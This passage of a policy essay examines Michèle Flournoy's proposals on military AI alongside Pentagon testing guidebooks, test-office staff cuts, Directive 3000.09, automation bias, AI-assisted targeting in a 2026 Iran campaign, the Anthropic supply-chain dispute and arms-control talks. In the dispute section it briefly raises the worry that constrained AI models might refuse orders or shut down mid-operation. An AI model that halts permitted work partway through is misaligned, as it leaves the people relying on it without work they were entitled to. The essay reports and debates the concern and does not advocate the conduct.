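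Finally, she demanded that vendors meet strict data protection and cybersecurity standards before selling AI to the military. She expected this to make AI safer for everyone, presumably because companies sell similar products to the public. The Pentagon has more power to impose such terms on a small defense contractor than on a large AI company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

### The Pentagon's testing guides

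Pentagon guidance later moved in the direction the 2020 report had recommended. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, called for continuous testing in its *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) and said the change would require better digital tools, newer test facilities and a trained workforce. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

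The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (February 2025) covers AI-enabled systems in general. It tells program managers to involve testers from the start of development, because developers keep refining a model and each version needs checking. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets a stated condition. They might prove that a drone's navigation software will never accept a route outside a set area. They can't prove that an image-recognition tool will correctly identify a civilian truck, because nobody can define mathematically what a civilian truck looks like.

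A second guidebook followed in September for drones and other machines that act with some independence. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that black-box parts lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios" and that the Pentagon's measures of how well people and machines work together are not yet mature. It advises testers to break a mission into smaller tasks, test repeatedly and keep checking the system over time.

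These are sensible answers to the problems that Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz had described, but a guidebook can only advise, not fund testers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon also had to update its policies to support its plans for modern testing.

### Cuts at the operational test office

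While Pentagon engineers were writing the second guidebook, the department was shrinking the office that independently checks their results. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. In a memo dated 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to cut "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", which he said made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly.

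Published staffing figures differ, possibly because the sources count different groups of staff, but all describe a deep cut. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel before the order. Hegseth capped it at 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, which would cut the total by 52 percent and the civilians by 63 percent. But Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the official had counted before the order. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

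The office had 173 weapon programs to oversee in 2025, which is fewer than two per person for a staff of 94 and almost four for a staff of 45. Staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but its report offers no evidence that useful weapons reached troops sooner as a result.

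The office's last two directors argued against the cuts in an article for War on the Rocks. They had their own institution to defend, but they also wanted the Pentagon to change its testing by combining newer tools with experienced testers, much as Flournoy had. Shanahan had likewise said that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test software that needs constant updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Critics of slow testing therefore had a case for reform, but cutting staff does not by itself make tests faster or better suited to AI.

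In 2026 the office also removed all its public reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes an August letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called transparency about major weapons one of the office's most important functions. The removal matters to Flournoy's argument because tests can't earn public trust if people never learn the results.

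### Waivers, the 30-day rule and the missing staff

Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, the Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules, but it can't override federal law, which requires a major weapon to go through operational testing before full production. Most AI tools are software purchases that fall outside that requirement, and the rules for testing them are largely Pentagon policy, so the board can waive much of what Flournoy wanted to strengthen. It could also use that power well, for instance to drop a duplicate test. Its value depends on which requirements it waives and whether anyone records the reasons.

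The strategy's 30-day target for adopting new models limits testing more for some tools than for others. Testers with the right pictures could run the 3,000 trials described earlier on an image-sorting tool in an afternoon, but 3,000 drone flights in 30 days would mean 100 a day. The Pentagon could gain time by testing models before their release, if the companies agreed, or by letting office staff use a new model first and approving it for targeting later. Unlike a single deadline for every use, the second option would fit Flournoy's idea of matching tests to risk.

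The January strategy also changed the meaning of responsible AI. The Pentagon had originally justified responsible AI much as Flournoy did, as a way to build trust and so speed up adoption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports that the strategy now associates the term with models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Flournoy had wanted the Pentagon to place more conditions on its vendors, while Hegseth was mainly concerned with vendors' restrictions on military use.

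According to GAO, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, when its responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts. Oliverio adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

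The 2022 plan leaves most testing to the military services and defense agencies, while the central division provides tools, guidance and oversight. The division's three people were not expected to test 378 uses of AI themselves, so the vacancies don't prove that individual systems went untested. But the vacancies left few people at the center who could notice an untested system.

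## Her position on human judgment, autonomous weapons and international rules

In her 2023 essay, Flournoy has software find and sort information but leaves judgment to people. A model that finds tanks in hours of video frees analysts for "what only humans can do", which is to work out what the discovery means. Commanders then decide what to do, ideally before the enemy can respond.

She has been less specific about what machines should never do. In a live interview in late 2021, transcribed by The Washington Post, she said some military uses of AI "will not be consistent with American values", but she didn't name any. She thought a war of robots against robots was "many, many years away". She saw the uses then spreading, such as sorting intelligence and predicting repairs, as benign and far from lethal.

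Flournoy's essay does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons. She endorses the Pentagon's existing rules as "a sound basis on which to build", so her position depends heavily on what those rules allow.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, nine months after Flournoy left office, and revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated copy that the revision kept this phrase, which American diplomats had long used in UN talks on these weapons.

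The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A ship's captain may switch on a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, because the captain has used judgment in deciding when and where to turn it on. By the same reasoning, a commander could send a drone to hunt for radar trucks within a set area for an hour and let it choose which ones to hit. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development and again before they enter service, but the deputy defense secretary can waive that review in an urgent case.

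Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision left the wording ambiguous and made it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, since no crew could approve every shot at a salvo of missiles. But "appropriate" has to cover both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that searches a city for days. The department that wants the weapon also employs the officials who decide what is appropriate.

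Flournoy's summary of the rules is accurate but incomplete. She writes that commanders must use careful judgment, keep a weapon within the conditions its model was trained for, and obey the laws of war, which require telling combatants from civilians. She doesn't mention proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Even if software can recognize a missile truck, someone must still decide whether destroying it justifies the danger to people in the apartment building beside it.

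She also writes that China may not be bound by the same ethical constraints, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. That implies stricter American limits than the directive sets. The directive is a department policy, so a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress.

Its scope is also narrower than her account suggests. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to leave out software such as Maven that ranks targets but does not fire on them.

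### Speed and review in the Iran campaign

In the 2026 war with Iran, which involved more than 13,000 strikes, US forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets, and plan groups of aircraft and weapons for attacks, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth said afterward that the United States does not let AI make lethal targeting decisions (Tarabay, Tiron and Judson, 2026). But a person can approve a strike without examining it properly.

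The roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours average one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each target may have had a much longer review. If 50 teams had shared the targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. At 5,000 a day, the rate an intelligence official gave for Maven combined with Claude, the same teams would have about 14 minutes. Planners also prepare many targets long before a war. The journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, cautioned that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Outsiders can't tell how closely anyone looked without knowing how many reviewers there were and what share of the targets was chosen in advance.

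There is better evidence that people trust machines too much under pressure, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries supervised by human crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

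Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an object, and some received advice from an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, but the result supports Flournoy's proposal to teach AI at every military academy. It also suggests that a short introductory course could increase over-reliance.

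The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that automation bias and short decision times "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. That is too strong as a general rule, since a team with an hour per target and authority to refuse is in a very different position from a Patriot crew with a minute. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, also worries more about generals putting too much trust in their dashboards than about killer drones.

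AI could also improve human judgment by saving time on other tasks. If software cuts the work of preparing a target from an hour to ten minutes, a team can spend the other 50 minutes checking that target or preparing five more. Flournoy hopes analysts will use the time to think. But she also wants commanders to decide faster than the enemy can respond, which encourages teams to prepare more targets instead. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the same pressure, with commanders leaving less room for deliberation when they measure success by the speed and number of strikes.

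The need for speed also varies. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a warehouse to bomb can often wait until the next day. The Pentagon could set a minimum review time for targets that aren't urgent. It could also plant deliberate errors in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Flournoy proposed neither, although the second would fit well with her plans for testing.

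Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment. Flournoy has since taken up the subject in an August 2026 lecture, for which Osher at Dartmouth's *Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?* (2026) listed the question of how to train officers "to ensure human accountability" for what AI does on the battlefield.

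### The Anthropic dispute

Flournoy's essay doesn't discuss what should happen when an AI supplier places conditions on the Pentagon, which became a major dispute in early 2026.

Anthropic's Claude had been the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks. Pentagon leaders then demanded the right to use commercial models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human intervention. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He also worried about who would oversee an army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot.

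The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Emil Michael, its research chief, told Pirate Wires that the two sides had negotiated over much more than these two issues. He accused Anthropic of leaking the most frightening ones to attract customers and recruits.

On 27 February, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that this came hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with help from Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March, which Toropin (2026) called unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The label effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and the government usually reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries.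 OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured every safety term Anthropic wanted. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

Both sides had serious arguments about the limits. A commander who has planned around a model needs to know that it won't refuse an order halfway through, and a company that knows its model is unreliable has good reason to keep it out of decisions to kill. Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after review. But if Hegseth described targeting correctly, the limit affected future weapons more than current operations.

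The Pentagon's choice of punishment is harder to defend, because the Pentagon could have bought another product. A group of former national security officials made this point in April in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes their argument that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy them.

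Other critics wanted Congress to make the decision instead of either side. In the Foundation for American Innovation's March letter, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), retired officers, former officials and technology executives asked Congress to write rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Unlike a contract term, a law would bind every supplier and defense secretary and would still apply if the Pentagon changed vendors.

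The courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

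Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...* (2026) names three of them, including Avril Haines, who wrote the 2020 testing report with Flournoy and Chefitz. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

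Flournoy did not sign the March letter and appears to have made no public statement on the dispute. Haines's signature does not show what Flournoy thinks about it.

### AI in nuclear command and control

Flournoy writes that the Pentagon has banned AI from its nuclear command-and-control systems and has urged other nuclear powers to do the same.

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States actually made a narrower commitment, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself but allows software that helps people detect an attack, as long as a person remains involved.

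In her essay, for example, Flournoy reports that US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, used AI from Rhombus Power, a company she advised, to help warn officials about the movement of nuclear-armed missiles. Such a warning could reach a president who has only minutes to decide. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who appeared with her in the 2021 interview, feared that one country's AI might wrongly report an imminent attack and provoke a real one. Having a human in the loop helps only if that person has the time and independent evidence to question the warning.

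### Shared norms, penalties and detection

Flournoy wants the United States to discuss AI with China, as it once discussed nuclear arms with the Soviet Union, and to agree on norms with its allies. In 2021 she also wanted talks with Russia, and suggested trying to take some dangerous cyberattacks and attacks on satellites "off the table".

The foundation she presents is the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an agreement among 193 countries at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. She writes that under it countries "must guarantee" human oversight of AI, but UNESCO recommendations aren't legally binding. Its guidance is that life-and-death decisions should not be handed to AI, but it contains no specific rules for weapons. The United States wasn't a UNESCO member at the time. It had left in 2018 and didn't rejoin until July 2023.

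A closer precedent was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department introduced in February 2023. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed it. It deals directly with military AI, but it isn't binding either, and China did not join.

Flournoy wants countries that agree on norms to threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international forums and legal action. As an example of legal action, she cites the United States' 2014 indictment of five Chinese military hackers. States that cause harm by breaking the rules could face retaliation, including military action in extreme cases.

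Each penalty requires proof of a violation, and she doesn't explain how anyone would get it. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but an autonomous drone may look the same as one with a remote pilot, and its owner could switch it from one mode to the other with a software update. Investigators might recover a crashed drone and show that it could choose its own targets, but they would also have to show that no person chose the target in that attack. The main evidence for that would be the attacker's own records. In the hacking case, American investigators could examine the victims' computers, and still none of the five men stood trial.

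Rules about effects would be easier to enforce than rules about software. If a drone kills civilians, investigators can document the deaths whether or not a person was in control. The laws of war already cover such cases, though, so a special penalty for AI would add little.

Military threats don't always undermine a norm. In 2013 the United States threatened to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty banning them and gave up most of its declared stockpile. Syria used sarin again in 2017, and the United States then bombed a Syrian air base. But rules on military AI lack the wide support that the chemical weapons ban already had, and inspectors have no equivalent of testing soil and blood for sarin.

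Flournoy also leaves unclear whether the penalties would apply to countries that never accepted the norms. If they did, China would have good reason to see the talks as a search for grounds to punish it. She ties military action to actual harm, which makes the threat more reasonable but also brings it closer to the ordinary right of self-defense.

### The talks in late 2026

In her 2023 essay, Flournoy did not mention the UN talks on autonomous weapons, although they had been under way for years. CIGI describes a broad consensus in those talks that existing humanitarian law applies to weapons that use AI. Governments have disagreed about whether new rules are also needed.

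On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the talks work by consensus, either country can block a treaty.

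Talks between the United States and China have also moved in the direction Flournoy wanted. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward.

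After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This earlier result may prove more useful because such a channel doesn't depend on inspections. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship by mistake, China could use it to explain the malfunction before the United States decided how to respond.
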